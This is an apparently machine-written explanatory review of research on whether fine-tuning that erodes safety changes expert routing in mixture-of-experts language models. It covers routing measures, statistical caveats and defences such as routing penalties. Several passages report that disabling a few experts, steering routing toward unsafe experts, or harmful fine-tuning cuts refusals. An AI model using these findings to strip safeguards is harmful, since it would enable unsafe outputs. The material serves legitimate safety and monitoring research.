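# Does reduced safety tuning change which experts a language model selects? The evidence from routing analyses

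## How expert selection works and how a change in it is measured

A mixture-of-experts model is a language model in which only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, process each token (a word or a fragment of one). A small component called the router scores the experts for every token, and only the highest-scoring ones run. Developers like the design because it lets them make a model larger without a proportional increase in the computation for each token. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes an open model with 6.9 billion parameters that uses 1.3 billion of them for each token.

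Most chat models have gone through safety tuning, which is training after pretraining that teaches them to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. Later changes to a model can undo some of this tuning, deliberately or accidentally. People usually detect the loss by reading the model's output. In a mixture-of-experts model, they can also look at which experts ran for each token at each layer. Researchers have asked whether a loss of safety tuning changes which experts run, and whether it can be detected there sooner than in the text. The answer depends partly on how the models work and partly on what counts as a change in expert selection, which is not obvious.

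### The layer, step by step

Language models of this kind are transformers: stacks of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network, in most or all layers, with *n* smaller networks. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, write the computation in a compact notation that covers most such models:

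1. The token reaches the router as its hidden state *h*, a long vector of numbers that represents the token at that layer.
2. The router is a matrix *R* with one row per expert. The product *Rh* gives one score per expert, and a score is high when *h* points in the direction of that expert's row.
3. A softmax turns the scores *z* into routing weights, *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). The weights are all positive and sum to one.
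4. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the largest weights. The others do not run.
5. Each chosen expert computes an output *f*ᵢ(*h*) from the same hidden state, and the layer returns the weighted sum Σ *p*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*h*) over the chosen experts.

The procedure repeats at every layer. OLMoE has 16 layers and picks 8 of 64 experts in each, so the model makes 128 expert choices for each token. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) point out in *Mixture-of-Experts* that two tokens in the same sentence can take different paths through the experts, and so can the same word in different contexts.

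Models depart from this outline in ways that affect comparisons between routes. ElKady and colleagues note that Mixtral and the DeepSeek models rescale the weights of the chosen experts so that they sum to one. Without that step, a token with a flat spread of weights would get a weak output because most of the weight fell on experts that never ran. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) examines routers that replace the softmax with a normalised sigmoid, which applies a sigmoid to each score separately before normalising.

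Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. In the layer described in *EMO* (2026), the router scores only the other experts, called routed experts. Shared experts are meant to handle what all tokens have in common, so that the routed experts can specialise. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a layer that picks 4 of 32 experts with one that picks 3 of 31 and always runs one shared expert, which reduces the possible combinations from 35,960 to 4,495. The layer with the shared expert performed slightly worse, and they left shared experts out of OLMoE.

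Without a countermeasure, training tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model this way, every token in the first layer went to a single expert at the start, and most of the others stayed unused throughout training. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty added to the training objective. It equals *n* Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ, where *f*ᵢ here is the share of tokens that go to expert *i* and *P*ᵢ is that expert's average routing weight. A newer remedy adjusts the selection directly. In the models of *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026), each expert has a bias that rises by 0.02 after a training step in which the expert got less than an even share of tokens and falls by 0.02 after one in which it got more. The layer picks the two experts with the highest sum of routing weight and bias, so an expert can be chosen without having one of the two largest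 routing weights.

Experts have no assigned subjects, and pressure to use them evenly during training can push unrelated jobs onto the same one. For each expert, *RouterInterp* (2026) took the 20 learned features that best predicted when the expert would be selected and grouped them by meaning. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to a recognisable kind of content. The 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 groups in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The groups were more related than arbitrary collections would be, so the mix of content each expert handles is not random. But it is varied enough that when a token stops going to an expert, we can infer little from that alone about what the model has lost.

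### Safety tuning and the places where its loss can sit

Safety tuning is usually part of two kinds of training that models go through anyway. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, including refusals. Preference tuning then raises the probability of answers that raters preferred. Both adjust existing weights, so there is no separate safety module to check for later.

The tuning of OLMoE suggests that a model's safety behavior may change with little disturbance to its router. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe prompts while still answering harmless ones that look similar, from 59.7 to 84.1. Meanwhile, the load-balancing loss on the tuning data fell from 12.22 to 12.16, where perfectly even use of the experts would give 8 by the formula above. The loss on GitHub code changed more, rising from 13.85 to 14.85.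 Muennighoff and colleagues also plotted how tokens spread over the experts before tuning, after it, and after preference tuning, and found about the same distribution each time. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for a Japanese fine-tune of Qwen3-30B, whose deepest layers kept the base model's values on two measures of how evenly tokens spread.

These figures are averages over many tokens, though. If half the tokens that used expert 5 moved to expert 9 and the same number moved from 9 to 5, none of the figures would change. Finer measures are needed to tell whether tuning changes which experts process particular harmful prompts.

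A model can lose safety tuning through further fine-tuning or direct edits to its weights. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, found that fine-tuning on data with nothing harmful in it can reduce safety as a side effect, and that the loss is larger when harmful examples are mixed in. They measured the loss with a harmfulness score, the share of a model's answers to harmful requests that a separate classifier judges unsafe. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, found that directly editing a few experts can be enough to remove safety tuning.

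The place where the change sits decides whether a router could register it at all. Write *R* and *h* for the original model's router and hidden state, and *R′* and *h′* for those of the changed model on the same input. The difference in scores then splits into two parts:

*R′h′* − *Rh* = (*R′* − *R*)*h′* + *R*(*h′* − *h*)

The term (*R′* − *R*)*h′* comes from a change in the router's own weights. This can be the only change made to the model, as in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), which trains only the final layer's router and keeps every expert and every other router frozen. The term *R*(*h′* − *h*) comes from a change in the hidden states that reach the router, which can happen even if the router itself is unchanged. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned with small add-on matrices attached only to the attention parts, so any shift they measured in the routing weights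 came from changes in the hidden states.

Changing an expert's weights alters the layer's output but not the scores that selected that expert, because the router acts first. The change can affect routing only in later layers, through the hidden states their routers receive. Attention and shared experts have no router choosing among them, so changes to their weights also affect routing only indirectly. A change in the hidden states may still leave the scores the same, because a linear router gives identical scores to any two hidden states whose difference its matrix *R* maps to zero, as Zhang and colleagues show in *RARE*.

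A change in routing does not show which part of the model was damaged, so it is not enough to conclude that the router needs repair. For the same reason, unchanged routing is only weak evidence that the model is undamaged.

### Three measures of a changed route

Researchers use three quantities to compare routes. They can compare two models' routes on the same input, which gives routing drift, or one model's routes on two inputs.

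**Kullback-Leibler divergence** compares two full sets of routing weights. For original weights *p* and changed weights *q* it is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

The result is zero when the two sets are equal, and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The order of the arguments matters because each term is multiplied by *p*ᵢ. The result therefore rises more when an expert that the original model used heavily loses weight than when an expert it hardly used gains weight. Kim and colleagues put the original, safety-tuned model first in their drift measure.

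**Jensen-Shannon divergence** removes the dependence on order. It takes the midpoint *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2 and averages the divergence of each set from it:

JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) uses base-2 logarithms, so the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Two flat sets of routing weights can never get near 1, because both give some weight to every expert. *RA-MoE* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the divergence by the difference between the maximum possible entropy and the average entropy of the two sets, where entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. Corrected values are not comparable with uncorrected ones.

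**Expert overlap** is the number of top *k* experts that two routes share, regardless of their weights. Muennighoff and colleagues call it router saturation and use it to compare saved copies of OLMoE from different points in pretraining with the final model. After one per cent of pretraining, up to about 60 per cent of the top-8 choices already matched those of the final model. They note that even with a 100 per cent match, the exact routing weights could still change.

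An overlap figure should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If two routes were each a random pick of *k* experts out of *n*, each expert in one would have a probability of *k*/*n* of being in the other, so the expected overlap would be *k*²/*n* experts. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so its expected overlap is one expert in eight, which is the 12.5 per cent that Muennighoff and colleagues give for random routing. The table shows the expected overlap for some of the open models that routing studies use, all from 2025 or earlier. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives the Mixtral configuration, and the other rows follow the specifications in Kim and colleagues.

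| Model | Routed experts per layer (*n*) | Shared experts | Chosen per token (*k*) | Chance overlap (*k*²/*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 0 | 8 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 2 | 6 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 0 | 8 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |

Real routers favour some experts over others, so two unrelated prompts will usually share more experts than the formula predicts. The formula gives a rough minimum, but pairs of unrelated prompts make a better control.

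A small example shows how much the measures can differ. In case A, the scores in a layer with four experts and *k* = 2 move from (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0) to (1.6, 1.5, 1.4, 0.0). In case B, they move from (2.0, 1.02, 1.00, 0.0) to (2.0, 1.00, 1.02, 0.0).

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Routing weights before | 0.51, 0.31, 0.11, 0.07 | 0.532, 0.200, 0.196, 0.072 |
| Routing weights after | 0.34, 0.31, 0.28, 0.07 | 0.532, 0.196, 0.200, 0.072 |
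| Kullback-Leibler divergence (nats) | 0.10 | 0.00008 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (base 2) | 0.04 | 0.00003 |
| Experts chosen before | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Experts chosen after | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Expert overlap | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The divergence in case A is more than a thousand times that in case B, yet the same two experts run. (Reversing the order of the divergence's arguments gives 0.12 nats for case A.) The mix of those experts still changes. If the layer rescales the chosen weights, expert 1's share falls from 62 to 52 per cent. In case B the weights barely move, but they cross a near-tie, so 27 per cent of the rescaled mix now comes from a different expert. The overlap in case B also falls to exactly the chance level, *k*²/*n* = 1. Case B would therefore look stable if only divergence were reported, as would case A if only overlap were.

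Much of the divergence in case A comes from expert 3, which does not run before or after the change. This effect can be larger in real models, where many experts receive some weight but don't run. In Qwen3-Omni, which has 128 experts per layer, ElKady and colleagues measured a routing entropy of 3.97 nats in the fifth layer and 3.12 near the end, against a maximum of 4.85 for perfectly even weights. When weights are this spread out, much of any divergence can come from experts that don't contribute to the output. With bias-based balancing, by contrast, two models with equal routing weights but different biases can choose different experts while both divergences stay at zero.

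Comparisons between studies also need care, because some measures depend on how many experts a model selects. Some papers report overlap as Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of shared experts divided by the number of distinct experts across both sets. If a model selects *k* experts per token, swapping one gives a distance of 2/(*k*+1). That is 0.222 for eight experts and 0.286 for six, so a model that selects fewer experts seems to drift more after the same single swap. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026) instead multiplies the share of changed selections by *k* to get the expected number of swapped experts per token. This reversed which of DeepSeek and OLMoE appeared to drift more.

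The measured overlap also depends on whether tokens are pooled. The OLMoE measure compares the chosen experts token by token. In *RASET*, Zhang and colleagues add up the routing weights over all the tokens they analyse, take the eight experts with the highest totals in each layer, and average the overlap over layers. The totals are steadier, but swaps on single tokens can cancel out. By default, they count eight experts whatever the model's own *k*. gpt-oss-20b runs only four of its 32 experts per token, so counting eight raises the overlap expected by chance from 0.5 experts to 2, and at least half of the counted experts do not run for any given token.

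Expert selection can also change for reasons unrelated to training. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* recorded expert selections for the same models at several numerical precisions, over about 120,000 token positions each, and found that storing the weights in fewer bits changes which experts run. Case B suggests that this happens because rounding can tip a near-tie. Small samples also add noise to any comparison based on token counts. *The Expert Strikes Back* shows that an expert with no specialisation gets a divergence above zero if it has processed few tokens, and simulates such an expert to estimate how much to discount. A drift figure is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

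### What "before it appears in the text" can mean

The claim that routing changes first has at least three readings, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

A signal can be early in the sense that it is available before the first word of an answer. The model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so the routes at the prompt's last token are already available by then. Kim and colleagues measure drift at that position. A monitor there could stop an answer before anyone sees it, a few tokens or a whole paragraph before the harmful part would have begun. Every signal from the prompt is early in this sense because of the order of computation, so a study also has to show that the signal predicts the answer.

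"Before" can also mean *at an earlier training checkpoint*, which is a saved copy of the model from some point in training. If routing drift on harmful prompts became clear at step 100 and the harmfulness score started to rise at step 300, the lead time would be 200 steps, and a developer who watched the router could stop the run in between. Kim and colleagues also track both quantities over training steps, so their study has data for both senses of "before", which are easy to confuse. If routes and answers both changed at step 400, the changed route would still precede the first word of every harmful answer, but watching it during training would have given no warning. The lead time in steps also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are and how large a change in each measure must be to count.

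The third reading is *on prompts whose answers have not changed*. Here the original and altered models refuse the same request in the same words, but their routes differ. This comparison does not involve time. Such a difference would be useful to an auditor who has both models but no prompt on which the altered one misbehaves. However, the same answer can hide a change in the output probabilities. If the probability of refusing falls from 99 to 60 per cent, a model that always takes the most likely next token still prints the refusal. An internal signal on such prompts therefore has to be more informative than the output probabilities, which anyone running the model can read without examining its experts.

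## The case that losing safety means a change of route

Kim and colleagues hold that a safety-tuned model refuses harmful requests largely because its routers send those requests to particular experts. On this view, further training can make the model unsafe without damaging those experts, by changing the routing weights enough that the model stops relying on them for harmful prompts. If models usually lose their safety tuning this way, anyone who has the original model could look for the loss by comparing its routes with those of the retrained model.

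The argument draws on three findings: removing a few experts makes a model refuse less often, fine-tuning shifts the routing weights of harmful prompts, and penalizing that shift keeps the model refusing. All three have decent experimental support. What they imply together is less clear, partly because the experiments changed routing by very different amounts.

### Experts that refusal depends on

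*SAFEx* (2025) looks for such experts by comparing three sets of prompts: plain harmful requests, the same requests reworded to get past safety tuning, and harmless requests. For each set *X*, it estimates how often each expert *e* runs:

*p*(*e* | *X*) = (token positions where *e* runs) / (all token positions)

It then lists the busiest experts for each set. It classes experts on both harmful lists as recognising harmful content, and experts on the list for plain requests but not the one for reworded requests as safety control experts. The reasoning is that the model tends to refuse plain requests and answer reworded ones, so an expert that is busy only on plain requests probably helps to produce the refusal.

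The test is to disable the experts and count refusals again. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts (128 in each of 48 layers), and disabling 12 of them lowered its refusal rate by 22 per cent.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, use pairs of prompts that contrast two behaviors, such as a safe and an unsafe answer. For each expert, they calculate the share of tokens that activate it on each side of the pairs, then rank the experts by the size of the difference. Pairing lets them isolate the effect of context in their work on another behavior, faithfulness to a source document. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but only one also contains the document. They count only the question's tokens, so the words they compare are identical and any difference in routes must come from the context.

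Fayyaz and colleagues changed which experts six models favored, without changing the models' weights. Favoring experts associated with safe answers raised the rate of safe answers by up to 20 per cent, and favoring those associated with unsafe answers lowered it by up to 41 per cent. The improvement came without extra refusals of harmless requests, which suggests that it was not only due to a general reluctance to answer. They conclude that safety tuning concentrates on some experts and leaves unsafe routes in place elsewhere.

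Figures like these need a baseline, because removing any expert might do some damage. *MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides one by comparing the effect of disabling random experts with that of disabling the five or ten experts most active on safety data, in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Disabling the most active experts reduced safety more in most settings. Qwen lost little safety on plain harmful requests but became much less safe on a harder set of coding-style requests, where even disabling random experts did substantial harm. DeepSeek, by contrast, lost more safety on the plain requests than on the harder ones.

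So some models do depend on particular experts for some kinds of refusal, but it is harder to say what those experts do. A random expert is usually less active than one from the top of a list, so removing it interrupts less computation of any kind, whether or not that computation concerns safety. The *SAFEx* definition of a control expert has a related weakness because it does not use the harmless prompts. *SAFEx* reports that expert activity on harmless requests resembles activity on plainly worded harmful ones. Some "control" experts may therefore handle plainly worded text and become less active when someone rewords a request elaborately.

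The counts in *SAFEx* also include the tokens of the model's answer. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so an expert that handles those phrases will be active whenever the model refuses. Removing that expert could well reduce refusals, but its activity is no use as an early sign of refusal, since the text of the answer already gives the same information. Counting only the tokens of the prompt would be a better way to find experts involved in the decision to refuse.

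### A thousand tests at once

A search for safety-critical experts has a multiple-comparison problem. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, or 1,024 in total. If a researcher tests each one for a difference in activity between harmful and harmless prompts, with the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 51 will pass even if none of them has anything to do with safety. For Qwen3-30B-A3B the figure is about 307.

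The expected number of false hits is the same whether or not the tests are independent, but the actual number varies more when they aren't. Each layer runs a fixed number of experts per token, so if one expert runs more often by chance, others must run less often. False hits can therefore come in groups, which may look like a meaningful pattern.

Ranking experts by the size of the difference removes the need for a threshold, but some expert will always rank first, even if every difference is due to chance. If every expert in OLMoE runs on 12.5 per cent of tokens for both kinds of prompt, and a researcher collects 10,000 tokens of each kind, the standard error of the difference in rates is √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875 / 10,000), or about 0.47 percentage points. The largest of 1,024 such differences will usually be more than three standard errors from zero, so the top expert would show a gap of roughly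 1.5 points by chance. Tokens from the same prompt also resemble one another, which makes the effective sample smaller. If the 10,000 tokens are equivalent to only 1,000 independent ones, the gap expected by chance rises to about 5 points.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 5 per cent by the number of tests gives about 0.00005 for OLMoE, which keeps the chance of even one false hit at or below 5 per cent but may also exclude experts with a real but modest role. *SAFEx* uses a different remedy, which it adapts from a statistical method called stability selection:

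1. Draw several separate samples of prompts from the same pool.
2. In each sample, rank the experts by how often they run and keep the top *N*.
3. Keep only the experts that make the top *N* in every sample.

Requiring an expert to appear on all three lists filters out most chance selections. If each list were an independent random draw of 51 of the 1,024 experts, an expert would have a 5 per cent probability of being on any one list and a 0.0125 per cent probability of being on all three. The expected number of experts on all three would be 0.13.

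However, the filter works less well when *SAFEx* uses it to find control experts, which should be busy on plain harmful requests but not on reworded ones. An expert counts as a control expert if it makes every list for the plain requests but misses at least one for the reworded requests, since a single miss removes it from the stable set for those requests. Suppose an expert has a 90 per cent probability of making any list, whichever kind of request it comes from. With five samples of each kind, it makes all five plain lists with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and misses at least one reworded list with probability 0.41. It therefore has a 24 per cent probability of counting as a control expert, even though it is equally likely to make either kind of list. Taking more samples makes the first requirement stricter and the second looser. A direct test of the difference in each expert's activity would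 avoid this problem.

Repeated sampling also can't remove a difference that is present in the whole pool. If the harmful prompts are longer than the harmless ones, or concern different subjects, every sample will have the same bias. (The next section takes up topic as a rival explanation of these routes.)

The removal tests are a better safeguard against false hits. Disabling experts that made the list by chance should have little effect on refusals, so a drop of 22 per cent from disabling 12 of 6,144 experts would be surprising if the whole list were noise. But this is evidence about the 12 as a group. Three of them could account for the entire drop, in which case a monitor that tracked all 12 would mostly be tracking irrelevant experts.

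### Fine-tuning and the routing weights of harmful prompts

Kim and colleagues reasoned that if refusal depends on particular experts, fine-tuning that makes a model less safe should move harmful prompts away from those experts. They tested this on OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In one condition, they fine-tuned each model on 5,500 harmless samples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. In the other, they used 5,000 samples from a dialogue-summarising task and 500 harmful ones. Each run made three passes over the data, or a little over 500 training steps.

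At intervals during training, they measured routing drift at the last token of harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They also had the model answer those instructions and used Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, to score the answers for harmfulness. Drift and harmfulness rose together in all six runs. The table gives the correlation between the two during training.

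| Model | Harmless samples only | Task samples plus harmful samples |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.982 | 0.968 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.898 | 0.945 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.935 | 0.993 |

Adding the harmful samples increased both the drift and the harmfulness. In OLMoE, the upper layers drifted much more than the lower ones. Kim and colleagues connect this to earlier research on other language models, which found that models start to distinguish harmful content around their middle layers.

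These high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Fine-tuning moves a model steadily away from the original, so almost any measure of that distance will rise with the number of steps. If harmfulness also rises, the two will correlate even if they are unrelated. For example, if one quantity grows in proportion to the number of steps and another grows with the square root of that number, their correlation over eleven evenly spaced points is 0.96, about the middle of the range in the table.

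The p-values have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues report values from 0.0001 down to 10⁻¹⁰, about what the standard test gives for eleven checkpoints per run. That test assumes independent observations, but each checkpoint in a run continues from the one before. More informative tests would be whether harmfulness jumps in the same intervals as drift, or whether runs with more drift end up more harmful than other runs of the same length.

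Average drift was also small, staying below about 0.003 on all three models and closer to 0.001 on OLMoE. For small changes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is approximately half the average squared proportional change in the weights. A drift of 0.001 therefore corresponds to weights rising or falling by about 4.5 per cent, for example from 0.100 to 0.1045. The small example in the previous section had a divergence about a hundred times larger, yet the chosen experts stayed the same.

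This leaves a gap between the first finding and the second. The removal experiments disable experts entirely, while fine-tuning changed their average weights by a few per cent. Small changes can add up over many layers, and some will swap one expert for another where the two were nearly tied. But the drift measure doesn't count swaps, so it can't show that harmful prompts reached different experts. Kim and colleagues also treat the experts with the highest routing weights on harmful prompts as the safety-critical ones. Those experts could have high weights on every kind of prompt, and a high weight doesn't show that removing an expert would reduce refusals.

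Harmless fine-tuning also caused drift, so drift isn't a specific sign of harmful training data. Kim and colleagues can reasonably reply that harmless fine-tuning also made the models less safe, so in their data the drift still accompanied a loss of safety. A fine-tune that changed routing just as much but left refusals intact would be harder to reconcile with their view. Their definition of drift also covers only harmful inputs, so it doesn't measure whether routing drifted equally on harmless prompts. A detector would need that comparison as one of its matched controls.

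The best evidence from Kim, Song and colleagues that routing contributes to the harm is a separate experiment in *SafeMoE*, the conference version of the work. They took fine-tuned models from points throughout training and made them use the original model's routing weights, and harmfulness fell. This avoids the problem of correlated trends because it compares the same checkpoint with and without its own routing. It also suggests that modest changes in routing weights can matter, which partly closes the gap between the first two findings.

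The experiment may not isolate the effect of routing, for two reasons. First, restoring any internal quantity from the original model makes the fine-tuned model more like the original, so we would want to know whether restoring something else, such as the output of a few attention components, works equally well. Second, the original routing weights depend on how the original model represented the prompt, so restoring them may pass on some of that information, including signs that the request was harmful. The size of the reduction in harmfulness matters as much as its direction, because any harmfulness that remains after the restoration must come from somewhere other than the routes.

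### What the routing penalty holds in place

The third finding comes from a training method. Kim and colleagues add a penalty that grows when the routing weights for harmful prompts move away from their original values:

*L* = average over harmful prompts and layers of KL(softmax(*z*/τ) ‖ softmax(*z′*/τ))

Here *z* is the original model's router scores at the last token of the prompt, and *z′* is the scores of the model in training at the same token. Dividing the scores by a small temperature τ exaggerates the differences between them, which concentrates the penalty on the experts with the highest scores.

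The method first records the original model's routing weights on 100 harmful instructions. It then alternates between ordinary fine-tuning and steps that reduce a penalty for departing from those weights, by default once per pass over the data. The penalty depends only on routing and uses no example refusals.

The effect on harmfulness was large in every model tested. In the table, "summaries" and "SQL" (writing database queries) each mean 5,000 task samples plus 500 harmful ones, and "harmful only" means 500 harmful samples alone.

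| Model | Training data | Before fine-tuning | After, no penalty | After, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Summaries | 0 | 62.0 | 5.0 |
| OLMoE | SQL | 0 | 64.0 | 17.0 |
| OLMoE, all weights trained | Summaries | 0 | 58.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Summaries | 3.0 | 49.0 | 0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | SQL | 3.0 | 37.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Summaries | 0 | 70.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | SQL | 0 | 72.0 | 4.0 |
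| gpt-oss-20b | Harmful only | 2.0 | 84.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Harmful only | 1.0 | 67.0 | 4.0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | Harmful only | 2.0 | 83.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Harmful only | 7.0 | 79.0 | 3.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Harmful only | 7.0 | 78.0 | 8.0 |

In the runs with a task, the penalty didn't achieve this simply by preventing the model from learning anything. OLMoE's score on summaries rose from 31.8 to 48.9 with the penalty, compared with 49.3 without it. The harmful-only runs had no separate task to learn, so it is harder to tell how much the penalty blocked learning in general. Scores on a broad knowledge test were close to or higher than those of the models trained without the penalty.

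Kim and colleagues' training results also help to answer the worry that drift and harmfulness appear related only because both grow over time. When they trained OLMoE with the penalty, drift and harmfulness fell together after about 150 steps, once the first round of penalty steps had taken place.

But something else changes when the penalty acts. Most of these runs left the routers frozen, so the penalty could work only by changing the hidden states that reach them. With *p* for the original routing weights and *q* for the current ones, both at temperature τ, the gradient of the penalty for one prompt at one layer is

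∂*L*/∂*h′* = *R*ᵀ(*q* − *p*)/τ

The penalty pushes the hidden state *h′* along the directions that affect the router's scores, until those scores produce the original weights again. For a layer with 64 experts, this restricts at most 63 directions, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. The same hidden state is also the input to the experts and, through it, affects all later layers. If some of the restricted directions also carry the information that a request is harmful, the penalty would preserve that information along with the routes, and the model might keep refusing because of that information.

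The evidence from individual layers fits both explanations. Applying the penalty only to OLMoE's top four layers protected it far better than applying it to lower ones, and applying it to the upper eight worked about as well as applying it to all sixteen. Kim and colleagues had seen that the upper layers drift most, and ran these tests to find a more efficient version of the method. The results don't establish that drift in the upper layers does the damage, because a penalty on an upper layer also constrains all the attention parts below it, which help to produce the hidden state that the upper router receives. A penalty on the first four layers leaves the attention parts of the other twelve free to change. We would therefore expect the penalty to work better on the upper layers even if safety depended on hidden states and routing only reflected them.

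Kim and colleagues also support their case with a run in which they trained all of OLMoE's weights. The harmful data could alter every expert in that run, yet the penalty still cut harmfulness from 58.0 to 2.0. They conclude that routing has a central role in the safety of these models. The result counts against the idea that harmful training inevitably ruins the experts themselves. But it doesn't separate the effect of routing from that of hidden states, because when all weights are trained, the penalty can change attention weights and earlier experts as well as routers.

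Kim and colleagues' comparison with other methods poses a problem for the strong version of the view. They tested four existing ways to protect a model during or after fine-tuning, none of which tries to preserve routing, and report that all four left substantial drift in OLMoE's upper layers. One of them, SafeDelta, selects which of the weight changes from fine-tuning to keep. Despite the remaining drift, it restored most of the lost safety on the summaries task, reducing OLMoE's harmfulness from 62.0 to 13.0. SafeDelta did much worse elsewhere, and on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with the SQL task harmfulness was 72.0 with and without it, so Kim and colleagues can fairly say that protecting routes is more reliable. But the OLMoE result would be hard to explain if drift in the upper layers itself made the model unsafe.

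The penalty also doesn't hold routes exactly in place. The experts that ranked highest on harmful prompts ended up with larger routing weights than they had in the original models. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is why Qwen1.5-MoE became slightly safer after fine-tuning, with harmfulness falling from 3.0 to 0. If so, changing the original routing can make a model safer, and distance from that routing is an unreliable measure of danger.

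### From lost safety back to a changed route

If all three findings hold up, changing a model's routes can make it unsafe, and preventing the change can keep it safe. A detector relies on the reverse inference, from a loss of safety to a change of route, which experiments that intervene on routes can't establish. They show that a change of route is one way to lose safety, but they don't show how often models lose it that way. That probably depends on which weights the training changed.

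Whether losing safety means a change of route may also depend on how the model became safe. *RASA* (2026) reports from preliminary experiments that safety fine-tuning of a whole mixture-of-experts model can succeed by strengthening experts that were already safe, or by biasing the router towards cautious routes, while some unsafe experts go uncorrected. The view that losing safety means a change of route is most plausible for a model that relies on its router for safety, because a change in routing alone could make it unsafe. Comparing routes would be a sensible way to detect that change. The stable averages that Muennighoff and colleagues found when they tuned OLMoE don't suggest a large shift of this kind, although averages over ordinary text could miss one that affects only harmful prompts.

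Sun and colleagues tested how much safety the router can add by itself. They took chat models, trained either only the router or only a selected group of experts, and measured the share of safe answers on two sets of difficult harmful requests.

| Model and part trained | WildJailbreak | Strata |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, no further training | 43.4 | 70.5 |
| Router only | 60.2 | 86.0 |
| Selected experts only | 76.2 | 88.5 |
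| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no further training | 75.3 | 88.0 |
| Router only | 84.4 | 78.0 |
| Selected experts only | 92.1 | 97.5 |

Training the router improved safety in three of the four comparisons but made Qwen less safe on Strata. Training the experts did better in all four. Sun and colleagues infer that rerouting tokens isn't enough when the experts that receive them lack the relevant ability. Supporters of the routing view can reply that losing safety is different from gaining it, because a router can fail to use capable experts that exist but can't make up for missing ones. The reply seems right, but it limits the claim, since safety then depends on the experts' weights as well as on the routing.

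The full *MESA* method treats the concentration of safety in a few experts as a weakness and tries to spread it more widely. It ranks experts by how often they run on a mixture of safety and general data, and gives each one a cost:

*C*(*f*) = 1 / ((*f* + α)(100 − *f*)²)

The rank *f* runs from 0 for the busiest expert to 100 for the least busy, and α is a constant. The penalty is lowest at *f* = (100 − 2α)/3, which is the 20th percentile with the α that Sun and colleagues use for DeepSeek and about the 27th with the α they use for Qwen. According to their tests, the busiest experts have little room to improve, while changes to rarely used experts tend to damage the model's general abilities. Another term keeps the choice of experts close to the original pattern.

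*MESA* then trains the selected experts and the router together. For harmful prompts, training shifts the router's weight towards lower-cost experts. For ordinary prompts, a penalty much like Kim and colleagues' keeps the routing close to the original. DeepSeek's rate of safe answers rose from 43.4 to 90.9 on WildJailbreak and from 70.5 to 95.0 on Strata. Its score on grade-school mathematics also rose, while one coding score stayed at 42.1 and another fell from 46.2 to 45.6.

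Training changed the model's routes on harmful prompts. Afterwards, the experts that were busiest on harmful requests overlapped less with the original safety experts and more with the experts that were busiest on coding tasks. In DeepSeek, the overlap between the busiest experts for coding and for Strata rose to 23 per cent. Harmful prompts had moved away from the experts that used to handle them, which Kim and colleagues associate with danger, yet the model became much safer. Routing drift can't distinguish a harmful change of route from a beneficial one, because a Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative and gives only the size of a change. To tell them apart, we would have to know what the experts on the new route do with the prompt.

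## The case that routing follows topic and safety sits inside the experts

Zhang and colleagues argue instead, in *RASET* and *RARE*, that a router chooses experts mainly by what a request is about. A question about locks would go to the experts that handle text about locks whether the model answers or refuses, and the refusal would come from computation inside those experts. If they are right, a model could lose its safety tuning and still send each prompt to much the same experts, so a monitor that compared routes might miss the loss.

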